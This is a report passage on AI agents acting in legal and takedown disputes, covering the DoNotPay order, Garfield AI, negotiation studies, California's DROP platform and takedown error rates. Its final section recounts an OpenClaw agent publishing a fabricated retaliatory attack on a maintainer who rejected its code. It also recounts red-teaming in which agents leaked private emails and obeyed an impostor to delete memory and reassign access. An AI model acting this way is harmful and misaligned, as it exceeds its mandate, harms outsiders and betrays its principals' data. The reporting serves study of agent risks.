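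DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final order followed in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000 and email the people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service works like a human lawyer, or make other claims about its performance, without reliable evidence. The order normally lasts 20 years. The FTC announced that the commissioners had approved it unanimously.

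The order regulates what DoNotPay tells its customers. It doesn't stop the company from writing demand letters, and it requires evidence only for the company's advertising claims. Subscribers got a notice and may get some of the money. The people who received the letters got neither, although some may have paid for a lawyer or paid a claim that nobody had examined.

A language model from 2026 could ask an assault victim better questions and write a more convincing letter. That makes testing more important, because a recipient is more likely to believe a claim is sound when the letter is fluent and cites the right statute.

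### Who may practise law

The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, also began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. US states generally allow only licensed people to practise law, and in June 2023 the Bar sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice alleging that its service amounted to unauthorised practice. DoNotPay replied that it had removed the products that generated legal documents.

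States define the practice of law differently. Typing a customer's own words into a court form is usually acceptable, but telling her which claim to bring, how much to ask for and what the law says about her case looks much more like legal advice. A dispute agent has to choose a ground for the claim, which is the most useful part of its work and the part most likely to require a licence.

In England and Wales, anyone may write a letter demanding payment for somebody else, but running a court case for them requires authorisation. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, the first law firm there to provide its services purely through AI. In February 2026 it authorised a second, LawFairy, which deals with immigration. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that no other country has yet taken the same approach.

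### Garfield AI and small debts

Garfield recovers unpaid business debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* names Garfield's founders as Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

Suppose the shoemaker trades in England, and a shop owes her £2,000 for boots. She uploads the invoice and correspondence to Garfield, an AI law firm, which can write a "polite chaser" for £2. If the shop still doesn't pay, a letter before action, the formal warning that a claim will follow, costs £7.50. The claim form and the document detailing the claim cost £50. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* gives these prices and reports that Garfield also applies for default judgment, manages settlement negotiations and prepares cases for trial.

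A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant made because the defendant didn't respond in time. The court doesn't hear evidence on whether the debt is real, so the shop can lose even if the boots arrived with split soles and it ignored the letters because it thought the matter was closed. The shop can ask the court to set the judgment aside, but it has to act promptly and give a good reason. An unpaid judgment can affect a debtor's credit record for six years.

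The SRA requires Garfield to get the client's approval before taking each step. It also bars the system from proposing case law, because language models sometimes invent court decisions. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance to protect its clients. The SRA also expected closer oversight of claims in the first months.

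The ban on case law removes one well-known kind of error, and small debt claims seldom need precedents anyway, but the letter to the shop can still get facts wrong. The client who approves it wants the £2,000, and she may not know or believe that the soles split. Her approval probably means the letter says what she wants, but it is weak evidence that the shop owes the money. The solicitors are a better safeguard for the shop, since they have professional duties to the court and could lose their licences.

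Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reported that about three-fifths of Garfield's users were non-lawyers, from sole traders to very large companies. More than a dozen law firms were also using it, many of which had no debt recovery practice. Young said Garfield didn't suit cases that needed a detailed assessment of legal costs.

In 2026 Garfield won its first trial. The client was a freelancer whom a hospitality business hadn't paid for human resources work. She used Garfield for the letters, the claim and her answer to a counterclaim. The firm then hired a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who argued the case at a three-hour hearing, according to the Law Gazette. The court found for the freelancer and dismissed the counterclaim.

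The software drafted the witness statements and court filings and handled the correspondence, and the client paid roughly £400 in fees. But a human lawyer represented her in court, so the headline of PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* overstates the software's role a little. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, Li said the case depended on whether there had been an oral agreement and what its terms were, which made it more complicated than a simple unpaid invoice. The court hasn't published its judgment, so outsiders can't tell how much the written preparation mattered. Still, £400 is very little for a contested trial, and without the software the freelancer might well have written off the debt.

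### Knowing when to settle

Most disputes end before trial, and a dispute agent therefore needs some idea of what the claim is worth. Let *D* be the debt, *p* the chance of winning, *c* what the claimant would still have to spend and *d* what the defendant would. Ignoring delay and any costs that the loser must repay, the claimant does better by accepting an offer above:

*pD* − *c*

and the defendant does better by paying anything below:

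*pD* + *d*

Suppose the shoemaker has a 70% chance of recovering her £2,000, and each side would spend another £200 going to court. On average, she would gain £1,200 and the shop would lose £1,600. Any settlement between these figures leaves both better off.

If an agent cuts the shoemaker's remaining costs to £50, the lowest settlement she should accept rises to £1,350, so she has less reason to compromise. Lower costs also make weak claims worth bringing, as they do with takedown requests. With a 10% chance of winning, she could expect to recover £200. The claim is therefore worth nothing if it costs £200 to pursue, but £150 if it costs £50. The shop probably owes nothing, but it would still save money by paying her up to £400 to drop the claim.

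The formula alone isn't enough to decide whether to settle, because the shoemaker may need the money this week, want to keep the shop as a customer, or care more about an apology. For this reason, US lawyers must follow their client's decision on whether to settle, and an agent needs the same kind of limit on its authority. Grok Bot paused before accepting Comcast's terms, which left that decision with Yang. The section on liability covers whether a client has to honour a deal that goes beyond the limit.

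Experiments give some idea of how agents fail when they bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate purchases with each other, some acting for consumers and others for merchants. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, so a user with a weaker model started at a disadvantage. Agents also overspent and agreed to unreasonable deals.

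*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) describes two of the errors in that experiment. In a "constraint violation", an agent ignored the budget its user had set. In a "negotiation deadlock", the agents failed to agree even though a deal would have suited both. Using its own bargaining games, the study linked such errors to biases that persist in more advanced models.

In the boot dispute, an agent commits the first error if the shoemaker tells it to accept no less than £1,200 but it settles for £1,000. Ordinary software around the model can prevent this by blocking any offer below the shoemaker's limit, much as it can block a takedown request against a whitelisted site. Deadlock is harder for software to prevent because the agent has to judge when the other side has reached its own limit.

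The people an agent negotiates with may also learn to pressure it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which people could easily exploit models through persistence and manipulative messages. It also cites Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that models gave way on trades where a person would have held out. A call centre worker who repeatedly refuses a refund may therefore do better against an agent than against an angry customer. Yang's bot refused three sales pitches, but refusing an extra service is easier than insisting on a payment.

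Bargaining skill matters less if the company knows something the customer doesn't. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which an expert seller knows what treatment the customer needs, as a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new part. Language models played both sides, and the researchers varied the models' goals.

Without a liability rule, sellers that had no stated goal or were told to pursue their own interest always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. No customer's agent entered the market, except when the models had the goal of making the whole market efficient, which brought participation close to 100%. With a liability rule that prevented inadequate treatment, every customer's agent entered. Self-interested sellers still overcharged when they could, which moved money from customers to sellers but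 didn't stop the trade.

A customer disputing a fee is in a similar position, because the company holds most of the records. The experiment suggests that a clear right to a refund could protect her more than a better negotiator would.

### Data deletion in California

Data deletion involves much less bargaining. California's privacy law gives residents a right to have many companies delete their personal information, and lets them appoint an authorised agent to make the request. The authorised agent has to be a person or a business, so the authority must be held by the company that operates the AI agent, not by the AI agent itself.

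The main difficulty is proving this authority. A company that receives a request from an authorised agent may ask for proof that the consumer gave signed permission. It may also ask the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the permission directly. It can't demand any of this if the agent holds a power of attorney under the state's Probate Code.

These checks stop a stranger from deleting somebody's account history, but they also take up time the client hoped to save. If an agent writes to 200 companies and half of them ask for confirmation, the client has 100 emails to answer. An agent with access to her inbox could answer them, but then the confirmations would no longer show that she knew about the requests.

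The ordinary right to deletion covers only information that a company collected from the consumer, but data brokers gather and sell information that people never gave them directly. California therefore passed the Delete Act, which created a single way to reach every registered broker. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to consumers on January 1, 2026. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* explains that one verifiable request directs every broker to delete whatever it holds about that person. An authorised agent may help with the request.

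A resident enters details such as an email address, and the platform hashes each one, turning it into a string of characters that is hard to convert back. The broker downloads the strings, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches. Even a small difference in the original detail produces a completely different string, so a broker that has only a resident's old email address won't find a match unless the resident entered that address too. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) recommends adding optional details, such as a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number, and says that the whole request takes less than ten minutes.

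Sign-ups for the platform grew quickly. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 by June 2, when the platform reached over 580 brokers. MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported more than 500,000 by late August.

Brokers had to start processing the requests on August 1. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's note *DROP is now live* says a broker has 45 days to delete the matching data, opt the person out of sales or determine that it has no match. It must then check for new requests at least every 45 days. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* gives brokers 90 days to act. That figure probably counts from the day the person filed, with up to 45 days for the broker to collect the request and another 45 to process it.

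Brokers must also keep a suppression list so that they don't collect or sell the same person's data again. Benesch's *The Era of Centralized Deletion Is Here* (2025) puts the penalty for ignoring a deletion request at $200 a day. A broker that held data on 10,000 of the people who signed up and ignored their requests for 30 days could in principle owe $60 million. CalPrivacy has said it will review how brokers handled requests in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026).

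Californians who only want data brokers to delete their data have little need for a paid agent, because they can fill out a free form in ten minutes. Agents still have work elsewhere, because the platform doesn't cover companies that collected data from their own customers, and brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public. A home address in a public property record can therefore stay online after every broker has complied. People in states without such a platform still have to write to each broker separately or pay someone to do it.

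## How often are automated takedown requests wrong, and whom do they hurt?

There is no reliable figure for how often AI agents' takedown requests are wrong. The companies that run the agents mostly report speed and volume. Some recipients publish how many requests they receive and refuse, and researchers once checked a large sample by hand. Both sources mix requests from people, older bots and language models, because a recipient usually can't tell who or what wrote a notice.

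### What WordPress.com refuses

Staff at Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, read the copyright notices it receives. TorrentFreak (2026) reports that WordPress.com received 2,431 notices between July and December 2025, 20% more than in the same months of 2024. Automattic rejected 86% of them entirely.

One sender, Enforcity, accounted for 34% of the notices. It sells copyright protection from $29 a month, mainly to creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content. According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Enforcity sent large numbers of AI-generated notices about content that did not exist, and Automattic could not act on 838 of them. Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy, told TorrentFreak that some notices linked to empty pages and others to keyword searches that returned no results on WordPress sites.

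Automattic says it contacted Enforcity several times from September 2025 and received assurances, but hundreds more notices arrived in January 2026. The notices had stopped by late February. Enforcity told TorrentFreak that the problem might lie in "technical or URL-structure factors" and that it was improving its AI's checks. It said it was also investigating whether someone else had sent some of the notices without permission. As evidence of its precision, it said that Google removes 95.6% of the addresses Enforcity reports, but Google may remove an address without anyone having looked at the page.

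Automattic suspects that such senders are paid for the number of reports they file, whether or not the reports are valid, but it hasn't published evidence of how Enforcity's staff or contractors are paid. Enforcity advertises a monthly subscription, which doesn't directly reward volume, although its website uses a claim of more than 350 million removals to attract customers.

Enforcity's 838 notices account for only a small part of the 86% rejection rate. Automattic rejected about 79% of the other notices. WordPress.com was already rejecting 83% of notices in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The table compares Automattic's figures for late 2014 and late 2024.

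| | July–December 2014 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notices received | 5,031 | 2,016 |
| Some or all content removed | 67% | 16% |
| Rejected as incomplete | 25% | 75% |
| Rejected as abusive | 8% | 8% |

Automattic counts a notice as incomplete if it lacks something the law requires or repeats an earlier notice about material the company has already dealt with. It counts a notice as abusive if the target is fair use, if copyright doesn't cover the material, or if the sender misrepresents who owns it. The share of abusive notices was the same in both periods, so the rise in rejections came from missing information and duplicates. Many of those notices may have been about material that did infringe.

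### Why a rejection isn't a false positive

Suppose an agent finds 1,000 sites that copied the shoemaker's photographs but leaves the signature off every notice. The host rejects all 1,000 notices, although the agent hasn't accused any lawful sites. Another agent completes every form properly and reports 1,000 sites, but 200 of them are as lawful as the boot reseller's. If the host removes all 1,000, its rejection rate is zero even though it has taken down 200 lawful sites.

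A recipient also can't calculate the false positive rate used in the earlier base-rate example, because it doesn't know how many lawful pages the agent checked but didn't report.

Rejection rates vary widely by recipient. In 2020, WordPress.com rejected 83% of takedown notices, Reddit 27%, Google about 10% and Microsoft's Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* (2021). These services receive different kinds of notices, but such large gaps probably also reflect how closely each company checks notices.

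Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025 gives the number of reports Cloudflare received about content it hosts, excluding those it considered spam. It counts a report as acted on if Cloudflare or its customer did something in response.

| Type of report | Received | Acted on | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 124,872 | 54,357 | 44% |
| Phishing | 131,405 | 40,596 | 31% |
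| Trademark | 4,861 | 1,316 | 27% |
| Sexual images shared without consent | 49 | 15 | 31% |

Cloudflare says it often takes no action because a report is incomplete or invalid, or because someone has already dealt with the content. If five people correctly report the same fake bank page, four of the reports may lead to no action. The 69% of phishing reports that led to no action could therefore include many accurate ones.

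In the second half of 2024, Cloudflare received 11,508 copyright reports and acted on 12% of them. Reports soon rose more than tenfold, and the share Cloudflare acted on rose to 44%. Paine, in *Innovating to address streaming abuse*, attributes the increase to work with several large rightsholders on illegal video streams. Cloudflare gave them an API for sending reports, told them which reports it couldn't use and checked their claims against its own data.

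The rightsholders sent far more reports, and Cloudflare could act on a larger share of them, so more automation doesn't necessarily make requests worse. Cloudflare's data could also show what a copy of the page would not, such as whether an account was carrying large amounts of video. But these figures only count the actions Cloudflare took. It resolved 52,704 of the 54,357 copyright reports automatically, usually in under an hour, and doesn't say how many of those removals it later checked.

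### Checking requests by hand

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield checked the targets of 1,800 requests to find out how many requests were wrong. The requests were a representative sample of the 108 million that Google Search received in six months of 2013. Nearly all of them targeted file-sharing sites, where bots should make the fewest mistakes.

Even so, Karaganis and Urban report in their summary of the study that 4.2% of the requests targeted the wrong content. They also report that 28.9% had features that cast doubt on the claim. For example, 7.3% targeted material with a reasonable argument for fair use, and 10.6% led to search results or link collections where it was difficult or impossible to tell which material the sender meant.

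The 28.9% covers doubtful claims, some of which may be correct, though people sometimes quote it as an error rate. The 4.2% is more reliable, but it covers only mistakes that a researcher could see by comparing the notice with the page. A notice about the reseller would have named the right photographs at the right address, so a researcher would probably have counted it as correct.

Google granted 97.5% of requests on average. Even if every request it refused had been aimed at the wrong content, 1.7% of all requests, or about 1.8 million in six months, would have been wrong and still succeeded. Most of them pointed to file-sharing sites, so the harm to lawful speech and business may have been small. Rightsholders make this argument, and Karaganis and Urban partly accept it but worry more about the same bots reporting pages on mostly lawful sites.

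The sample is now 13 years old, and nothing comparable exists for notices written by language models. Google still seems to comply with most requests. In 2025 it removed 54% of the addresses reported to Google Search and took no action on 3%, according to TorrentFreak. Most of the others weren't in its index or had been reported before. Excluding those, Google removed about 95%.

TorrentFreak also found that the biggest sender, Link-Busters, had a good accuracy record. Link-Busters appears to report only a limited set of problem sites, mostly shadow libraries, which offer pirated books. An agent that searches the whole web for anything resembling its client's brand has a much harder task, even if its language model is far more capable than Link-Busters' software.

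In 2025, other senders reported Wikipedia entries, dictionaries, *New York Times* articles and government websites. TorrentFreak says Google usually catches such mistakes as long as the site has an audience and a reputation. The boot reseller's four-month-old shop has neither. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2025) likewise says that automated notices do the most harm to independent creators, bloggers and small businesses, who can't afford to fight back.

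### The mistakes nobody counts

Wrongful removals are the hardest mistakes to count because the host thinks it was right to remove the material. A host's statistics include the bad requests it recognises and refuses. But if it mistakenly accepts a bad request, it records a valid notice and a removal, and the mistake comes to light only if somebody complains successfully.

YouTube publishes more about complaints than most companies. Its matching system, Content ID, made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, and uploaders disputed 0.51% of them, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders won 67% of those disputes, so claimants lost or gave up about 8.7 million claims. Some of these may have been valid, since an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't answer in time. Nobody knows how many of the other claims were wrong, but if 1% were,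 that would add about 25 million. Most Content ID claims leave the video up and send its advertising money to the claimant, which may be one reason few uploaders dispute them.

Uploaders object more often when YouTube removes a video after a request through its public form, and they contested 9.9% of those removals in 2025. YouTube reviews each counter-notice before forwarding it to the person who made the claim, and it accepted fewer than 25% of the counter-notices about removals in the second half of 2023. It says it rejects those that don't meet the legal requirements or don't explain why the uploader has the right to use the material. Some rejections are justified, such as when a counter-notice says only "I gave credit to the copyright owner". But YouTube also rejects counter-notices from uploaders who are in the right but explain it badly, and those removals still appear correct.

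A better count would start with a random sample of removals and ask the owner of each page for evidence, but that is difficult for outsiders to do. When Google removes a page from its search results, the page stays online and Google makes the notice public. Once a social media company deletes a post, there may be nothing left to examine. Meta doesn't publish its notices as Google does, according to Courtney Radsch, who studies media policy at the Open Markets Institute (Waugh, 2026, *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*). Researchers therefore know most about search results and much less about Facebook and Instagram, where a small business may have most of its customers.

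### itch.io and the wrong label

In December 2024, itch.io's registrar disabled the site's whole domain after BrandShield, acting for Funko, reported one fan page (see the section on filing). BrandShield may well have been right about the page. The companies involved still disagree about what was on it and who caused the shutdown.

Funko said the page imitated the development website for its video game Funko Fusion. BrandShield told Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content, and Gizmodo's *Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked* treats it as undisputed that Funko's intellectual property appeared on the site. Leaf Corcoran, itch.io's founder, said that as far as he could tell, a user had made a fan page with screenshots and links to the official site. These accounts may describe the same page, since a fan page with official screenshots can look a lot like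 an official site.

Corcoran objected mainly to the label "fraud and phishing". In a post quoted by Video Games Chronicle, he guessed that BrandShield had chosen it to get a faster response than an ordinary copyright notice would, and he called the company "the malicious actor". He offered no evidence of its motives. Funko and BrandShield both denied asking for more than the removal of one page.

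The registrar, iwantmyname, apparently blamed itch.io. Kowatek's *Itch.io platform briefly goes down due to “AI-driven” anti-phishing report* quotes a statement that the domain came back "after the registrant finally responded to our notice". Corcoran says he had answered days earlier, when he removed the page. Both could be true if nobody at the registrar had read his first message, and TechPowerUp says that seems to be what happened. TechPowerUp puts the outage at around eight hours, during which visitors couldn't reach the site through its domain name to buy games whose developers had nothing to do with the fan page.

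BrandShield says that people decide what to do about its AI's findings. But it isn't clear whether software or a person chose the words "fraud and phishing", or whether anyone considered how a registrar would respond to them. Corcoran is also guessing that the registrar's shutdown was automatic.

Testing how well BrandShield's AI recognises its clients' brands wouldn't have prevented the outage, because the page did use Funko's brand. Corcoran also removed the page, so BrandShield could count the case as a correct detection and a successful takedown. To measure the harm its agent does, an operator has to check what the agent alleged, whom it wrote to and how the recipients responded.

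### Samantha Shokin's recording

During the pandemic, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of "Bre Petrunko", a traditional Bulgarian song. She later put it on YouTube, where it gained 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had removed it because a company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright.

Gault (2026) reports in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that the musician sent YouTube two counter-notices. She had the original recordings and a history with a distributor, and she expected YouTube to understand once she explained, but it rejected both notices. The second time, it said it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" and told her to contact the copyright holder. She wrote to Media Nov, got no answer and couldn't find a working phone number. Loopmasters, which sells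 her recording in a sample pack for music producers, also wrote on her behalf and heard nothing.

Media Nov replied once Gault's outlet, 404 Media, contacted it. It blamed its spam folder for the silence, promised to investigate and asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership. It also said it held certain rights connected with the song and mentioned Philip Koutev, a composer whose 1963 arrangement made the song popular. A new arrangement of an old song can have its own copyright. The company didn't answer when 404 Media asked which work in Media Nov's catalogue had prompted the complaint, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026).

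Media Nov withdrew the claim minutes after asking for proof. It gave the odd reason that the video had "not generated revenue or received views", and said it still planned to take legal action over the underlying dispute. YouTube restored the video about a day later.

Media Nov advertises automated takedown requests and "AI-powered content recognition" on its website. The company told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels, and those that 404 Media examined paired repetitive electronic music with AI-generated pictures. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that Media Nov was incorporated in October 2025, according to the Irish company register, although the company claims on its website to date back to 1996. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, told 404 Media that the company was probably using AI to identify tracks and filing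 the requests automatically.

He may be right, but he was judging from the outside, and Media Nov hasn't said how it came to file this claim. It's also unclear whether a person at YouTube read Shokin's counter-notices.

An honest mistake is possible. DJs had bought Shokin's voice from Loopmasters and used it in dozens of tracks. If one of those tracks was in Media Nov's catalogue, software could have correctly matched the voice but treated her original as the copy. YouTube warns that its own Content ID system makes this kind of error with songs built on licensed beats. The sound alone wouldn't show which recording came first, though the upload dates would have been a strong clue.

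Without the reporter, Shokin's video might still be missing, and YouTube would have counted the case in its figures as one accepted removal request and two rejected counter-notices.

### Takedowns for hire

Some senders know that their requests are false. YouTube's reviewers try to separate these requests from mistakes. In the second half of 2023, they classed 6.5% of the removal requests sent through the public form as invalid, for example because the sender left out information or used the copyright form to complain about a trademark. They judged another 6.2% to be abuse, meaning that the sender had probably lied about owning the copyright. YouTube says common culprits include people who want to hide criticism, businesses attacking a competitor and "backdaters", who pretend to have published the material first.

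Abuse was much rarer in the tools YouTube reserves for approved users. Its reviewers found almost none in the version of the form for large rightsholders, and under 1% in a tool that finds copies of a creator's videos. This suggests vetting senders works, although reviewers may also be less suspicious of companies they know.

Waugh reports that sellers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr offer takedowns from about €20 per request, and that some promise to remove "defamatory" links, although copyright notices aren't meant for defamation claims. Someone using the name DRF Corporation filed more than 10,000 requests with Google. One removed the second Press Gazette article described earlier from Google's results, and Google restored it after a few days. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) reports that a follow-up story by the trade site Search Engine Land was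 also removed from the results.

In November 2026 The Dog Book, which sells photo books about dog breeds, sued a rival in a federal court in Florida. According to Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, the complaint alleges that the rival hired a contractor to get The Dog Book's social media accounts banned. In October, Meta had received six copyright notices against The Dog Book's Instagram posts, all filed in The Dog Book's own name, and acted on them.

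A man then contacted The Dog Book, took credit, and said a client was paying him $1,000. He offered to withdraw the notices if The Dog Book took its pages offline for 30 hours so he could collect the fee. When it put the pages back too soon, he complained that he hadn't been paid. The Dog Book says it has lost more than $600,000. The defendants haven't yet responded in court, and no court has tested these allegations.

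Most fraudulent takedown attempts seem to fail. Lumen, a project that collects takedown notices, found 33,988 fraudulent attempts to use copyright notices against articles in Google's results between June 2019 and January 2022, according to York University. About 300 succeeded, or just under 1%. The true number is probably higher, since undetected frauds aren't counted. Abuse can be worthwhile even at that rate. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that a business can automate 1,000 claims and be satisfied if ten work.

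Language models make such claims easier to write, and Paine says they already help people flood reporting systems with poor or malicious reports. However, there is little evidence so far that they make false claims more likely to succeed. In 2024 OpenAI banned a small number of accounts that had used its models to draft complaints about Vietnamese independent news outlets. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) says the complaints were generic and that all the targeted posts it could identify were still online. 404 Media's *A 'Law Firm' of AI Generated Lawyers Is Sending Fake Threats* describes an invented firm that used copyright threats to try to frighten website owners into linking to its supposed clients. The people who had the Press Gazette and Dog Book material removed needed only a form and a false statement.

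An operator needs different checks for mistakes and for dishonest clients. It can catch many mistakes by having the agent open the page and compare dates. To catch a dishonest client, it has to ask for proof that the client owns the work before the agent sends anything. Otherwise even a careful agent will write a clear, well-documented request based on a lie. A later section covers the law on senders who lie.

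### What slower requests would cost

Refusing to automate also hurts people, because a fake bank page can collect passwords within minutes of the first text message that links to it. In early 2025, Cloudflare automatically resolved 62% of reports about phishing pages it hosted, and its median time to act on such pages was under an hour. It uses human review for most other kinds of abuse, and those reports took a median of 5.7 days, including time to notify the customer. If phishing reports took that long, a typical fake page would stay up for days after being reported.

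Many victims can't find and report every copy by hand. Dominic Young, who runs the payments company Axate, told Waugh that copyright owners effectively have to police the whole internet themselves, and that the most they usually get is a removal. A large publisher can hire Link-Busters to do this, but a woman whose former partner has posted intimate pictures of her on dozens of sites has to find every copy, look at it again and fill in a different form for each site, and the pictures may reappear the next day. An agent that did this for her would spare her a great deal, and she could reasonably accept some mistakes in return.

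Cloudflare has people review reports of sexual images shared without consent, so victims may wait days for an answer. Cloudflare received only 49 such reports in six months, probably because most victims write to the website or social media company that shows the pictures.

Mistaken notices also hurt the creators who pay services like Enforcity to send them. People do copy and repost what OnlyFans creators sell, and $29 a month is far less than a lawyer would charge. But a notice about an empty page doesn't protect the creator. It also takes up staff time that could have gone to someone else's genuine complaint, and it may make staff more suspicious of the next notice from the same sender.

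The argument for fast, automatic requests is strongest when the page contains the proof. A page that imitates a bank's login screen and sends the password to a stranger has no innocent explanation. An intimate picture is harder to judge, because the agent usually has to take the client's word that she is the person shown and didn't agree to its publication. Even so, keeping a lawful picture offline for a few days usually does less harm than leaving an unlawful one up. The argument is much weaker for Shokin's recording or the reseller's boots, where a few days' delay would have done the sender little harm and the facts that mattered weren't on the page.

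## What do agents do to outsiders when nobody is watching?

An agent that mistakes a lawful shop for a fake one is still doing its assigned job, but some agents have acted against outsiders in ways nobody asked for. The best documented case began in February 2026 with a small change to some free software.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and a maintainer accepts or rejects it. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change that, by its own measurements, cut the time for one operation by 36%. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile displayed the crab and lobster emoji common among users of OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email,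 chat, files and a schedule.

Shambaugh closed the proposal, commenting that the task was for human contributors. He explained why in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his blog, The Shamblog. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. He had spent longer describing it than he would have spent making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

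The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then looked up Shambaugh's own contributions and found that the project had accepted one of his changes, which gave a 25% gain. It accused him of hypocrisy in a post of about 1,100 words on its blog and linked to the post under the closed proposal. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on the same blog, the agent listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and called the result "a permanent public record". One of the lessons it noted was "Research is weaponizable".

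Shambaugh says the post contained obvious fabrications. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story and quoted him saying things he had never said. He guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotes because his blog blocks AI tools. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article.

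### What the operator had set up

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. In a statement published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote to. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

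The operator told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and manage its own schedule. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told it to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work there instead of getting messages. The operator therefore supervised the agent mainly through its public posts, and could read them only after they were published. Having a person approve each post beforehand could have stopped the attack.

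OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called a "soul" document. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down when it was right. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included the rule "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks.

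The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an AI. Activity data on The Shamblog shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. It also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them.

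This is good evidence that software ran the account, but weaker evidence that nobody told the software to retaliate, because one short message during those eight hours would have been enough. The only activity records come from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and they don't include the operator's private messages.

Even an honest operator might not know where the agent's instructions came from. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own soul document, and the operator couldn't say when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared. The operator may have written it, or the agent may have added it after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

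Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, because either way someone can now produce a personal attack easily and anonymously. He is right about the people attacked, but a client deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know whether it can attack someone when the client never wanted it to.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

The same month, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) described two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an email account, long-term memory stored in files, access to the chat service Discord and its own virtual machine, where it could run commands without restriction. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

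Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions. The researchers were mostly strangers to the agents they approached, as a web host, a debtor or an angry reseller would be to a commercial agent.

The agents often obeyed outsiders. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed to find a lost email. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine that didn't concern him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal the Social Security number in one of its fictional owner's emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it without removing the number, bank details or medical information. A dispute agent holds similar material about its client, and sometimes about the other side.

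An impostor could also fool Ash. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel they had been using, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. The researcher then got it to delete its memory files and reassign administrative access. Similarly, the shop that owes the shoemaker £2,000 could write to her agent under her name and tell it to settle for £200.

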